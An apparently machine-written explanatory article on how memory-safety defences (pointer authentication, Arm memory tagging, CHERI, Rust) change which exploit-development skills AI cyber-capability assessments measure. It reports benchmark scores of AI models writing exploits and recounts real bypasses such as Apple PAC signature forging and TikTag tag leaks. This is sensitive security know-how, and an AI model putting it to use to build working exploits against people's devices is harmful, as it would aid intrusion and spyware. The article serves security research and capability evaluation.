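# How memory tagging, CHERI and memory-safe languages change which exploit skills matter in AI assessments

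## How a memory bug becomes an exploit, and where each defence intervenes

Memory corruption happens when a program reads or writes memory it should not, usually because of a bug in C or C++ code. Both languages leave bounds checks and memory management to the programmer. An exploit is an input that uses such a bug to do something an attacker wants, such as running their own code on the victim's machine. In *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) put memory-safety bugs at around two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in major system software, a share that has held for over two decades.

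AI developers and outside researchers now test whether language models can write exploits, and most of those tests use memory-corruption bugs in C and C++ programs on conventional hardware. Three newer kinds of protection change what writing an exploit involves. Arm's memory tagging gives memory and pointers small tags that must match. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, uses pointers that carry limits on how they can be used. Languages such as Rust rule out most of these bugs before the program runs. Following a single bug from start to finish is the easiest way to see which exploit skills lose their value under each protection.

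### One bug on an unprotected machine

A small, hypothetical chat server written in C lets users set a display name. For each name, the server reserves 32 bytes on the heap (the pool of memory from which a running program requests space) and copies in whatever the user sent without checking its length. The heap also holds session records. Each record contains, in order, a flag marking whether the user is an administrator, a pointer (a stored memory address) to the user's status text, and the address of the function that formats replies. The machine has no protections, and its addresses are the same every time the server starts.

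Someone sends a name 500 bytes long and the server crashes. A crash alone is of little use to an attacker, who now has to triage the bug by working out where the surplus bytes land, whether their values can be chosen freely, and whether they overwrite anything important. Many bugs go no further than this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old bug that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in the video library FFmpeg. The bug lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but the researchers judged that it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

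The chat server gives the attacker more options, because opening and closing sessions can place a session record directly behind the name buffer, where the surplus bytes overwrite it. Replacing the record's status-text pointer gives the attacker an exploit primitive, a limited power gained from a bug. The next time the server displays the status, it prints whatever is at the address the attacker chose, which makes a read primitive. When the user edits the status, the server writes the new text to that address, which makes a write primitive. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) models this as a loop in which one memory error corrupts a pointer, and the corrupted pointer causes further errors that are more useful to the attacker than the original.

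To use a write primitive, though, the attacker has to know which address to write to. Addresses on this machine are the same on every run, so the attacker can look them up in a private copy of the server. Where addresses change from run to run, the attacker first needs an address leak, which means reading a pointer out of the live server and calculating the other addresses from it.

The attack can then take two forms. In a control-flow hijack, the attacker overwrites the address of the reply function, so the next reply makes the server execute instructions in an order the attacker chose. In a data-only attack, the attacker sets the administrator flag, and the server still runs the code its programmers wrote, but with one wrong value. Szekeres and colleagues use nearly the same example and point out that which variables matter for security depends on what the program means, so a defence at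 this stage has to guard all of them. Data-only attacks can also do much more than set a flag. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert note in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (2026) that earlier researchers chained corruptions of ordinary data to make real programs perform arbitrary computations.

Either way the attacker arrives at a goal: other people's messages, say, or control of the whole server.

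### The steps as separate skills

Each step is a sub-capability, meaning one separately testable skill within exploit development:

- triggering the bug, which includes reaching the faulty code
- triage
- building a read or write primitive
- leaking an address
- bypassing a mitigation, that is, a defence that leaves the bug in place but makes it harder or impossible to exploit
- hijacking control flow
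- changing data without a hijack
- turning the resulting control into the attacker's goal

Some benchmarks already score this way. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the route to an exploit into 16 flags, grouped in five tiers, for 41 known bugs in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. An automatic grader checks the flags. To test for a general read primitive, for example, it places a random number outside the memory region the engine normally confines itself to, and gives credit only if the exploit returns that number.

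In the May 2026 results, which count the best of three runs per bug, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the faulty code in all 41 cases, triggered 24 bugs and built primitives inside the engine on 12, but got no further. Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered five bugs and built no primitives. Both models would have scored zero on a test that counted only code execution. Mythos Preview triggered 37 bugs, built general primitives on 21 and executed its own code on 18.

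*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to the operating-system kernel, the privileged core that controls the rest of the machine. Each of its 45 tasks targets one primitive: an address leak, control of the instruction pointer, a heap read, a heap write, or a write to an arbitrary address.

### Kinds of bug

The chat server's bug is a spatial error, an access outside an object's bounds. *DualGuard* (2026) defines a temporal error as an access at the wrong time, which is typically after the program has freed the object. Suppose the server frees a session record at logout but keeps a pointer to it. The attacker's next message may be stored in the same memory, and the server will then read its text as if it were a session record. According to *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a program with complete spatial and temporal safety would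 be immune to every memory-corruption attack, including data-only attacks.

Some bugs do not fit neatly into that two-part scheme. In type confusion, a program treats one kind of object as another, and in an uninitialised read it uses memory that still holds old contents. Jacobs and colleagues put uninitialised reads at about 10% of recent zero-day vulnerabilities.

A logic bug is a gap between what code does and what its security rules require, and it involves no memory error. For example, a password-reset page might never check who is asking. Automatic tools struggle to find logic bugs because the program never takes an easily recognisable forbidden action. Logic bugs can still help a memory-corruption exploit. Carlini and colleagues report one in which the Linux kernel reveals one of its own pointers by design, so the attacker can learn an address without exploiting a memory error.

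Bugs also differ in who knows about them. A zero-day is a vulnerability not previously known to exist. An N-day is public and has a patch, but many machines have not installed it, and attackers can use the patch to find the bug. ExploitBench tests models on N-days and gives them the patch.

### Randomised addresses and sandboxes

Most current systems have some defences against the attack described above. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at unpredictable locations, so an attacker with a write primitive doesn't know which address to overwrite. KASLR does the same for the kernel each time the machine boots. Both depend on keeping these locations secret, and a single leaked address can reveal them.

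A sandbox confines a program, or part of one, so that an attacker who takes it over does not gain access to everything else. V8's heap sandbox, for example, replaces raw pointers in the engine's heap with limited indices into a table, so a corrupted object can no longer point directly to an arbitrary address. An attacker with primitives inside the sandbox needs a further step to get out.

Real targets don't always have these defences where they are needed. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system that gave full control of a server over the network. The exploit didn't need to leak the address of the code it reused, because FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's load address. It also didn't have to get past a stack canary, a secret value checked before a function returns to detect an overflow, because the compiler had not put one in the vulnerable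 function. This was a complete exploit of a serious target, but it required fewer of the listed skills than one might assume.

### Four ways to intervene

A defence can prevent the bug, stop the bad access every time, detect it with some probability, or merely make exploitation laborious.

Whether a defence stops an attack or only probably detects it matters a good deal when the attacker can try again. Szekeres and colleagues observe that a defence that relies on randomness or secrets always has some chance of being defeated. A memory tag has four bits, so it can take 16 values. If the values are random and equally likely, a stray access matches the tag by luck one time in 16, and an exploit that needs *k* independent stray accesses goes undetected with probability (1/16)^*k*, or one in 256 for two. These odds no longer apply if the attacker learns the tags. A lucky guess or leaked secret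 can't defeat a deterministic check, although the check can still have gaps in what it covers.

Carlini and colleagues expect defences that work mainly through friction to weaken most against AI, because models running at scale get through tedious steps quickly. They class KASLR as a hard barrier rather than friction, which is a little odd because Watson and colleagues class ordinary ASLR as probabilistic, and one of the Linux exploits Carlini and colleagues describe starts with Mythos Preview using a separate vulnerability to get around KASLR. A leaked kernel address defeats KASLR, although persistence alone may not get a blind write past it.

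The table compares what four defences check and when. One of them, pointer authentication (PAC), is an Arm feature that puts a short cryptographic signature in a pointer's unused bits.

| Defence | What it checks | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Rust | Ownership, types and array bounds | At compile time, with some bounds checks at run time | Prevents the bug, or halts the program at the bad access |
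| CHERI | Whether a pointer is genuine, within its bounds and has the right permissions | At each memory access | Stops the access deterministically |
| Memory tagging (MTE) | Whether the pointer's tag matches the memory's tag | At accesses to tagged memory | Detects a bad access with some probability |
| Pointer authentication (PAC) | Whether a pointer's signature is valid | Before the program uses a signed pointer | Makes forged pointers hard to use, but allows the bad write |

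In the chat server, safe Rust prevents the oversized copy from writing past the end of the buffer. With CHERI, the processor stops it at the 33rd byte. With tagging, the write into the session record causes a fault unless the two tags happen to match. Under PAC, the write succeeds. If the server signs the address of its reply function, the hijack fails when the server tries to use the forged address. But the administrator flag has no signature, so an overflow just long enough to reach it still works. PAC therefore blocks the skill of redirecting a function pointer but not that of corrupting nearby data, while a defence that acts at the first bad access blocks nearly all the skills used after that point.

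The stronger defences also have gaps. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024) explain in *CHERI* that CHERI does not address uninitialised values, some type confusion, or use of stack memory after its release. Jacobs and colleagues add that an attacker with a type-confusion bug can substitute one valid CHERI pointer for another and gain a coarse form of control-flow hijack. Rust's guarantees do not cover unsafe Rust, the marked sections in which the programmer is responsible for memory safety. None of the four defences would detect the fault in the password-reset page.

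Defences that together protect C code can fail when that code shares a program with Rust. Jacobs and colleagues built a graph of attack steps and found 55 minimal combinations of C and C++ defences that blocked every attacker goal. When they modelled the same C code sharing a program with safe Rust, only four of the 55 still blocked them all. Many C defences tolerate an invalid pointer until the program uses it, whereas Rust assumes that every pointer it receives is already valid. This result is about designs and assumes that nothing isolates the C code from the Rust code, but a gradual move to Rust produces mixed programs of this sort.

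### What a score on one step is worth

A model's score in an AI assessment may mean less when the target's defences block the step on which the model earned it. A model may be excellent at turning heap overflows into write primitives, but that skill is of no use on a machine that stops the overflow. Another model with a lower score might be better at finding the gaps that remain.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from older defences. With the main defences switched off, the researchers gave models 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. They then re-ran the successful cases with those defences on. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turned a V8 bug that crashed only a debugging build into full code execution. With ASLR and the sandboxes back on, it could no longer derive the addresses it needed, and the sandboxes blocked its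 forged objects.

| Model (May 2026) | Successes, defences off | Successes, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

The defences lowered every score and widened Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 from about three to one to fifteen to one, though three successes are too few for a reliable ratio. On the kernel tasks alone, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 22 to 12 without the defences and 8 to 3 with them. The defences in this experiment were randomised addresses, stack canaries, the V8 sandbox and a restriction on what unprivileged Linux processes can reach. Unlike memory tagging and CHERI, none of them checks each memory access as it happens, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to how either would affect the same models' scores.

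## Pointer authentication on Apple devices since 2018

Apple was the first company to ship pointer authentication (PAC), in its 2018 A12 chip, and every new iPhone since has had it. Researchers and spyware makers have therefore been attacking PAC for years, much longer than memory tagging or CHERI in consumer devices. Their attacks are the best available precedent for what happens when hardware makes an easy exploit step hard.

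### Signing and checking a pointer

A pointer on an Apple device has room for a signature because it takes up 64 bits and the address space needs far fewer. Azad (2019), then a researcher at Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, explains the scheme in a study of the iPhone XS. The processor computes the signature from the pointer, a secret 128-bit key and a 64-bit context value:

signature = truncate(F(key, pointer, context))

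F is a block cipher, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key, and truncation keeps only as many bits as fit in the spare part of the pointer. Two of the five keys are for pointers to code (IA and IB), two are for pointers to data (DA and DB) and one is for larger blocks of data. The keys are in processor registers that ordinary programs cannot read. An attacker who reads all of a program's memory will find many signed pointers but can't use them to sign a new one.

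The context value ties a signature to a place or a purpose. According to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, the context for a return address (where a program resumes after a function finishes) is the location where the address is stored. If an attacker copies the address somewhere else, the context changes and the signature no longer matches. For plain function pointers, however, Apple sets the context to zero, so an attacker can copy one signed pointer over another and the signature stays valid.

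The reply-function address in the chat server from the previous section is a plain function pointer. With PAC, the attack on it goes as follows:

1. The server signs the function's address and stores the signed pointer in the session record.
2. The attacker uses the write primitive to replace it with an address of their own. The write succeeds.
3. Before the next reply, the processor recomputes the signature and compares it with the bits in the pointer.
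4. The two differ. On the chip that Azad studied, the processor then puts an error code in the pointer's top bits, and the program crashes when it tries to use the pointer. Apple now describes a failed check simply as an abort.

So a write primitive alone no longer lets the attacker send the program to any address. They can still change the unsigned administrator flag, or swap in another function pointer that the server has already signed, though there may be few of these and none may be useful. To send the program to any other address, they need a valid signature.

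Guessing a signature is normally impractical. Azad worked out that the A12's signatures are 24 bits long, which allows about 16.8 million values. A wrong guess in the kernel usually crashes the whole phone, and the signatures change at every restart, so failed guesses don't narrow the search. At one restart a minute, a correct guess would take about 32 years on average. But Azad estimated that an attacker could try all 16.8 million values in about 15 minutes at one place in the kernel where a wrong guess caused no crash. LLVM's *Pointer Authentication*, the documentation of a widely used compiler project, describes PAC as a strong probabilistic protection, which is fair as long as wrong guesses set the attacker back.

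### Code that signs for the attacker

Azad started with a separate bug that let him read and write kernel memory, and he tried to use that access to run code of his choice. In theory, Arm's standard design had three weaknesses against an attacker with that access. The keys might be readable in kernel memory, an ordinary program might be able to make signatures that the kernel accepts, and signatures made with one key might also be valid for another.

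None of the three worked on Apple's chip. The kernel appeared to load the same keys at every start, which would have been a serious weakness, yet the signatures for the same address kept changing across 30 restarts. Azad never established how Apple did this, but his best guess was that the chip mixes in a random secret that no software can read.

The remaining target was the system's own signing code. Any system with PAC must contain some, because legitimate pointers need signatures, and an attacker who can pass it a pointer and read back the result can forge signatures. Apple had removed the obvious routines that could be used this way, but Azad found a kernel routine that checked a pointer and then signed it again even if the check failed. The new signature was then wrong in a predictable way, so an attacker could work out the correct one without breaking the cipher.

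The iPhone XS, the first iPhone with PAC, went on sale on 21 September 2018. Azad reported his PAC bypass to Apple 100 days later, on 30 December, and published it in February 2019. Apple had already released a test version of iOS with a fix on 19 December, and Azad suspected that somebody else had reported the problem first.

Azad still called PAC a solid and worthwhile mitigation, and he thought Apple could harden it until strong forgeries became rare. That had not happened a year later. In *iOS Kernel PAC, One Year Later*, Azad (2020) counted five kernel bypasses that he had reported in February 2019 and presented five new ones for iOS 13.3. He called Apple's design a dramatic improvement on Arm's standard but said it still had fundamental problems against an attacker with access to kernel memory.

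In April 2019, Beer, also of Project Zero, published an exploit that worked on a user-space process with PAC switched on. It chained calls to existing functions inside the process, which had full administrator rights and no sandbox (Beer, 2019).

### Guesses that never crash

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early, which is called speculative execution. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but measurable traces remain in its internal state. In *PACMAN* (2022), Ravichandran, Na and colleagues used these traces to attack PAC on Apple's M1 chip. Their method makes the processor check a guessed signature only speculatively, and the traces show whether the guess was right. A short signature is normally safe because a wrong guess causes a crash, but here the processor discards the result of the check, so an attacker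 can keep guessing without causing one.

MIT's *Researchers discover a new hardware vulnerability in the Apple M1 chip* reports that the PACMAN attack works even against the kernel, and one of the researchers advises developers not to rely on PAC alone. Some of the alarm at the time was overdone, because PACMAN requires an existing memory-corruption bug and only bypasses the protection PAC had added. The Hacker News (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that software features cannot patch the hardware mechanism but developers can still patch the memory bugs.

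In *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025), which introduces a later defence based on memory tagging, Apple concedes that its original PAC implementation had timing differences that could reveal a valid signature. Apple says it designed the new tag checks from the start to prevent similar leaks. A forecaster who only counts past bypasses will miss how a known bypass of one defence can shape the design of the next, as it did here.

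### Attacks that avoid signed pointers

FORCEDENTRY was an iMessage exploit that needed no tap from the victim. Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, attributed it to the surveillance company NSO. According to Beer and Groß (2022), the attack began with an ordinary heap overflow in an image decoder. The attackers then built a fake object instead of trying to run their own machine code. Every object in Apple's Objective-C language carries a pointer to its class, which determines what code runs when the program uses the object. Before iOS 14.5, Apple did not sign this pointer, and the attackers used the one in their fake object to make the phone evaluate an expression hidden in the attachment.

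The expression came from NSExpression, an Apple feature normally used to filter lists. Since 2007, such expressions have also been able to call functions by name, so a long enough one is effectively a program. It runs entirely on Apple's own code, and the attacker doesn't need to forge code pointers.

The attackers then escaped the sandbox using only logic bugs. They sent a second expression to a more privileged process, wrapped in objects that made the process treat it as safe and evaluate it. Beer and Groß conclude that neither PAC nor memory tagging affects this stage. Their conclusion does not cover the heap overflow at the start of the attack, which is the kind of error memory tagging is designed to catch.

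Apple signed the class pointer in iOS 14.5 and restricted what expressions could do in iOS 15.1, but attackers could still use the technique. The Black Hat talk *Apple's Predicament* (2023) showed that they could completely bypass the new restrictions in iOS 16. Beer (2023) found another NSExpression payload in the sandbox escape of an iPhone exploit chain that Google and Amnesty International discovered in April 2023. The security company Trellix traces the idea back to a hacking-contest puzzle from 2019, two years before FORCEDENTRY came to light.

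### Bypasses in working spyware

Most of what the public knows about PAC bypasses in real attacks comes from a handful of captured exploits. Some were used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the security company Kaspersky discovered through odd traffic from iPhones on its office network. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) describe a chain of four zero-days, built for iOS versions up to 16.2. The chain included stages written as NSExpressions and a PAC bypass for newer iPhones, so the attackers both avoided signed pointers and defeated the signatures. Kaspersky's account does not explain how the bypass worked.

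After getting past PAC and gaining read and write access to all of the phone's physical memory, the attackers in that chain still had to defeat Apple's Page Protection Layer, which keeps a compromised kernel from tampering with the tables that control memory permissions. They bypassed it using hardware registers that Apple had never documented and that its own firmware did not use.

In April 2025 Apple fixed CVE-2025-31201. According to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.4.1 and iPadOS 18.4.1*, the flaw might have let an attacker who could already read and write memory bypass PAC, and it may have been used in an extremely sophisticated attack on specific people. Apple deleted the vulnerable code, which suggests an implementation flaw, although Apple's brief description would also fit signing code that an attacker could reuse.

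Two exploit kits that came to light in March 2026 are more informative. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1, versions that Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023. Five of the 23 are PAC bypasses for the browser, and together they cover the whole range:

| Bypass (developers' name) | iOS versions |
|---|---|
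| breezy | 13 to 14.x |
| breezy15 | 15 to 16.2 |
| seedbell | 16.3 to 16.5.1 |
| seedbell_16_6 | 16.6 to 16.7.12 |
| seedbell_17 | 17 to 17.2.1 |

Google lists no public vulnerability number for any of the five bypasses, and no version in which Apple fixed them. Their names suggest two techniques, each adapted as iOS changed. If that is right, two techniques worked across a range of iOS versions for which the developers needed five different browser memory bugs. One bypass is listed for versions up to 16.7.12, although Apple fixed the last of those browser bugs in 16.7.5. The kit also contains modules for bypassing PAC in the kernel.

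The second kit, DarkSword, is built the same way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that the kit covers iOS 18.4 to 18.7, using one browser memory bug for versions before 18.6 and a different one for later versions. Both bugs are followed by the same PAC bypass, which uses a flaw in dyld, the component that loads a program's libraries. Google first saw the kit in use in November 2025, and Apple fixed the dyld flaw in iOS 26.3, after fixing both browser bugs. In both kits, the PAC bypasses outlasted the memory bugs, which could be replaced.

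DarkSword's developers also didn't need to defeat the protections that stop an iPhone from running unsigned machine code, because they wrote every stage in JavaScript.

The main cases differ in what the attacker had before reaching PAC:

| Case | First known | What the attacker already had | Way past PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azad, iPhone XS kernel | December 2018 | Kernel read and write | Reused signing code |
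| FORCEDENTRY | 2021 | Heap overflow in an image decoder | Avoided signed pointers |
| PACMAN, M1 kernel | 2022 | A memory-corruption bug | Guesses checked through a side channel |
| Operation Triangulation | 2023 | Code execution through a font bug | Avoided signed pointers early on; later bypass not explained |
| CVE-2025-31201 | April 2025 | Read and write | Implementation flaw |
| Coruna | February 2025 | Browser read and write | Five bypasses, not explained |
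| DarkSword | November 2025 | Browser read and write | Implementation flaw in dyld |

In most of these cases the attacker could already read and write memory. PAC was built for that situation, and it is also when an attacker has the most freedom to look for a way around PAC. None of the publicly known methods involved breaking the cipher.

### How the attackers' work changed

On the unprotected chat server, a single overwrite turned a write primitive into a control-flow hijack. On an iPhone, that step became a separate task, and both kits include a PAC bypass for it between the browser bug and the sandbox escape. Securelist's *Coruna* (2026), Kaspersky's analysis of the Coruna kit, describes a first stage that identifies the browser version and then selects a matching memory exploit and PAC exploit.

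The new step calls for skills quite different from those needed to turn an overflow into a write primitive. Azad had to read compiled kernel code, because Apple leaves the PAC operations out of its published source code. The PACMAN researchers had to measure the behaviour of an undocumented processor, and the FORCEDENTRY developers needed an unusually good knowledge of what Apple's libraries can do. An AI model that builds read and write primitives in a browser engine, as some did in ExploitBench, would be at the start of this step on an iPhone, and its score would be weak evidence of whether it could go further.

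*Attacking iPhone XS Max* (Black Hat, 2019) reports that PAC also made many of the team's own kernel vulnerabilities unexploitable on the new phones, although they found an old bug that got past it. This is good evidence because it comes from attackers describing bugs they had kept private, including those that stopped working.

Contest results suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. *Hack Different*, by Zhou and Xie, notes that after PAC arrived, no one broke into an iPhone at a hacking contest for more than two years, until two teams broke into an iPhone 11 at TianfuCup 2020. Zhou and Xie's team used bugs that dated back to iOS 3 and iOS 6. They acknowledge that Project Zero had reported a remote iPhone exploit in 2019, so such attacks were still possible in the meantime. Contest results also depend on who enters and on the prizes, and Apple was adding other defences over the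 same period.

Exploit prices are even weaker evidence of how hard iPhones are to attack. *An Apple a Day Keeps the Exploiter Away*, a 2022 review of iOS security, notes that the exploit broker Zerodium had come to pay more for a full no-tap attack on Android than for one on iOS. The review argues that iPhones had become harder to attack despite the lower price, because Apple had sped up its hardening and was learning from each attack, for example by signing more kinds of pointer after researchers had bypassed PAC.

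The extra work of defeating PAC also falls mainly on whoever develops the bypass first. A surveillance company's customer was using parts of the Coruna exploit kit in February 2025. By that summer a suspected Russian espionage group had the same exploits, and by the end of the year a financially motivated group operating from China was using the whole kit on fake finance websites. Securelist found that one of Coruna's kernel exploits was an updated version of the one used in Operation Triangulation. The later users did not need to know how to defeat PAC. An assessment that gives a model a working bypass would likewise measure whether the model can use one, a much more common skill than inventing one.

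### PAC as a precedent for later defences

Someone using only PAC's history in mid-2025 to predict how a new hardware memory defence would fare would have expected an outside expert who already had strong access, such as kernel read and write, to bypass it within months of release. They would have expected the weakness to be in the software around the hardware or in timing leaks, and the cryptography or the basic check to hold. They would also have predicted that the vendor would fix each bypass quickly once it learned of it, but that new ones would keep appearing. Well-funded spyware makers would keep private bypasses for long periods, and some attackers would use logic bugs to avoid the defence altogether.

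I would be fairly confident about the last of these predictions and much less so about the timing. 

PAC is one defence from one company, so the three months it took to be bypassed are a single data point. It also acts late, when the attacker can usually already read and write memory. The first bypass of a defence that stops the first bad access could plausibly take longer and look different.

The public record is also biased in both directions. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, though Azad's list of failed approaches and the Black Hat team's remark about its dead bugs are exceptions. A count of successful bypasses therefore makes PAC look weaker than it was to the people attacking it. But spyware makers keep their successes secret, which makes PAC look stronger. Coruna's bypasses go back to iOS 13, but Google captured the first parts of the kit only in February 2025, and a count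 based on public vulnerability numbers would still miss all five browser bypasses.

These attackers did not all face the same version of PAC. Apple repaired the routine that Azad used, signed the class pointer that FORCEDENTRY relied on, and removed the code behind CVE-2025-31201. Each bypass worked against particular versions of iOS, which is why Coruna's developers needed five of them. Past bypasses are therefore weak evidence about whether a given attacker, or a given AI model, could bypass PAC on a current phone.

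Apple says PAC has been very successful at making exploitation more complex. The company has an obvious interest in that claim, but the kernel bugs that PAC made unusable and the separate bypass modules in both kits support it. Predicting only whether someone would bypass the next defence would have been easy to get right and not very useful. An assessor would learn more from how much new work each bypass takes and how long it keeps working.

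## Arm memory tagging on Pixel phones

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) acts at the first read or write that goes to the wrong place, whereas pointer authentication acts only after an attacker has changed memory. Google's Pixel 8, released in October 2023, was the first phone to support MTE, so researchers have had three years to attack it on real hardware. They have found several ways to bypass it, and the most serious ones don't depend on guessing a tag.

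### How tagging works

MTE divides memory into 16-byte blocks called granules and gives each one a 4-bit tag. A pointer has a tag of its own, in bits that the address doesn't need. With the chat server, tagging works like this:

1. A user sets a display name. The allocator (the code that hands out heap memory) reserves 32 bytes, or two granules. It picks a random tag, say 5, writes it to both granules and puts it in the pointer that it gives the server.
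2. Each time the server uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags and allows the access if they match.
3. An oversized name runs past byte 32 into a session record whose tag is 9. The tags differ, so the server crashes and the record stays as it was.
4. When the server frees the name buffer, the allocator gives that memory a new tag, and any leftover pointers to it stop matching.

The server's source code stays the same, because the allocator assigns the tags and the processor checks them. Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)*, Google's guide for app developers, notes that turning on tagging for an app covers only the heap. Developers have to rebuild the app to catch errors on the stack, the memory that functions use while they run.

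All of an object's bytes usually share one tag, so tagging misses an overflow from one part of an object into another, as *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) notes. If the chat server's programmers had put the name inside the session record, just before the administrator flag, a long name could overwrite the flag and MTE would not detect it.

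### The odds of passing a check

Random tags let one stray access in 16 through. An allocator can do better against a linear overflow, in which the program writes consecutive bytes past the end of an object and so can't skip the next object. If the allocator alternates odd and even tags, neighbouring objects never share a tag, and the processor always catches the overflow at the neighbour's first byte. This stops the oversized display name, which is a linear overflow.

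However, each object now has eight possible tags instead of 16, which makes it easier to exploit a stale pointer to freed memory. *TIKTAG* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how two allocators choose a new tag when a program frees memory. Android's standard allocator, Scudo, alternates odd and even tags by default. It picks a new tag that differs from the old one, so the tag of the first object to reuse the memory never matches a stale pointer. The attacker has to make the program free and reuse the memory again and hope that the original tag comes back. Chrome's allocator adds one to the tag each time, so the next tag is predictable, although an attacker can rarely control exactly how often a program frees a given address.

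Memory tagging protects against a large share of real bugs only probabilistically. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) cites Microsoft's analysis of its own vulnerabilities, in which about 26% were uses of freed memory and about 27% were heap accesses that jumped past the neighbouring object. An attack using either kind of bug has about a 6% chance of passing the tag check if the allocator uses all 16 tags.

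A one-in-16 chance per attempt is too low for most serious attackers. Brand (2023), who examined MTE for Project Zero in the series "MTE As Implemented", assumed that a top-tier attacker wants an exploit to work about 95% of the time. Reaching 95% would take 47 attempts, and each failure crashes the target and may alert somebody. *Beyond Tag Collision* (2025) notes that web servers and browsers restart their worker processes after a crash, so an attacker can keep probing and learn from which guesses crash. But crashes are a real obstacle when the target doesn't restart. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) rejects the common view of MTE as just a debugging tool, arguing that MTE will very probably make most memory-safety exploits unreliable and detectable.

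### Checking now or checking later

In synchronous mode, the processor stops the program at the offending instruction, and the bad write never takes effect. In asynchronous mode, the program continues until it next enters the kernel, either to request something or because a timer goes off, and the kernel then kills it. A third mode, asymmetric, checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously. Asynchronous checking is faster, and Google's guide recommends it for released apps that are already well tested.

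Asynchronous mode gives the attacker a short period in which the check has failed but the program is still running. On the hardware that Brand tested, the timer went off every 4 milliseconds, so it had a 5% chance of interrupting an exploit that took 0.2 milliseconds. The exploit also had to avoid making system calls during that time. Brand exploited a simulated bug in a small JavaScript interpreter by corrupting data that the program's crash handler relied on, which took only 0.08 milliseconds.

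Synchronous mode had a smaller gap in Linux at the time. If a program passed the kernel a pointer with the wrong tag, the kernel returned an error and let the program continue. Few programs treat that error as serious, and some retry. In Brand's demonstration, seven reads failed without crashing the program, and the eighth succeeded because the tags happened to match.

### Learning the tag or doing without it

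Brand sorts bypasses into two groups. In a known-tag bypass, the attacker finds out the tag and makes sure that the bad access matches it. In an unknown-tag bypass, the tags don't match and the attacker gets away with it, for example by finishing before the kernel notices. Brand judged how hard each would be from four starting points:

| Attack | Learning the tag | Doing without it, asynchronous mode | Doing without it, synchronous mode |
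|---|---|---|---|
| Web page against the Chrome process that displays it | Trivial | Probably trivial | Techniques should be rare |
| That process against the rest of Chrome | Probably possible in many cases | Probably possible in many cases | Techniques should be rare |
| Android app against a system service | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | Techniques should be rare |
| Remote message against a messaging app | Probably impossible in most cases | Good enough bugs very rare | Techniques should be rare |

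The web page has an advantage because it can run its own JavaScript inside the target and so time the processor closely. Brand expected either kind of browser technique to work with many different bugs, much as the iPhone exploit kits used one PAC bypass with a series of browser bugs. An attacker targeting a messaging app would have to redo most of the work for each app and each bug.

In 2023, Brand still called MTE by far the most promising way to improve the security of C and C++ software, but predicted that it would not end memory-corruption exploits, mainly because of speculative execution. Spectre-type attacks use the traces that speculative execution leaves in the processor to read memory, including pointers and their tags.

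Brand also looked for a quicker method that would show directly whether a speculative tag check had passed. Tests on pre-production hardware showed no difference between passing and failing checks.

### TikTag

Kim and colleagues found the difference that Brand had missed, on the Pixel 8 and Pixel 8 Pro. Brand's test made only one checked access, but on the Pixel 8 the difference appears only with two or more in quick succession. Kim and colleagues also found a second signal, which appears when a program writes a value and immediately reads it back. Another team had independently discovered one version of the first signal, in work called StickyTags.

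The attacker in the study already knows of a memory-corruption bug but not the tags of the objects involved. In the browser case, a victim visits the attacker's web page with random tagging and all of Chrome's usual defences turned on. In the kernel case, the attacker runs an unprivileged process on the phone and wants to take over the kernel.

PACMAN had used speculation to test guesses at PAC signatures, and TikTag does the same for tags. The attacker makes a pointer with a guessed tag and gets the processor to speculatively use it and then access a second, harmless memory location. The processor loads that second location into its cache, a small store of recently used data, if the guess is right, but tends to stop before loading it if the guess is wrong. Either way, the code should not have run, so the processor discards the results, including any tag fault, and nothing crashes. But the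 cache keeps its contents, so the attacker can time a read of the second location to see whether the guess was right. There are only 16 possible tags, so the attacker can try them all quickly.

Kim and colleagues suspect that Arm's designers were trying to save time. A failed check suggests that the processor has gone down the wrong path, and an Arm patent describes cutting speculation short on such evidence.

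The attacker then frees and reallocates the target object until its tag matches, and only then triggers the bug. The researchers ran each attack 100 times on a Pixel 8:

| Target | Attack | Successes out of 100 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 engine alone | Leak one tag | 100 | 3.0 s |
| V8 engine alone | Linear overflow, all 16 tags | 98 | 13.5 s |
| V8 engine alone | Use after free, all 16 tags | 97 | 10.7 s |
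| V8 engine alone | Use after free, odd and even tags | 98 | 6.1 s |
| Chromium browser | Leak one tag | 95 | 2.5 s |
| Chromium browser | Linear overflow | 97 | 16.1 s |
| Chromium browser | Use after free | 95 | 21.9 s |
| Linux kernel, slightly altered | Leak one tag | 100 | 3.4 s |
| Linux kernel, slightly altered | Use after free | 97 | 6.9 s |

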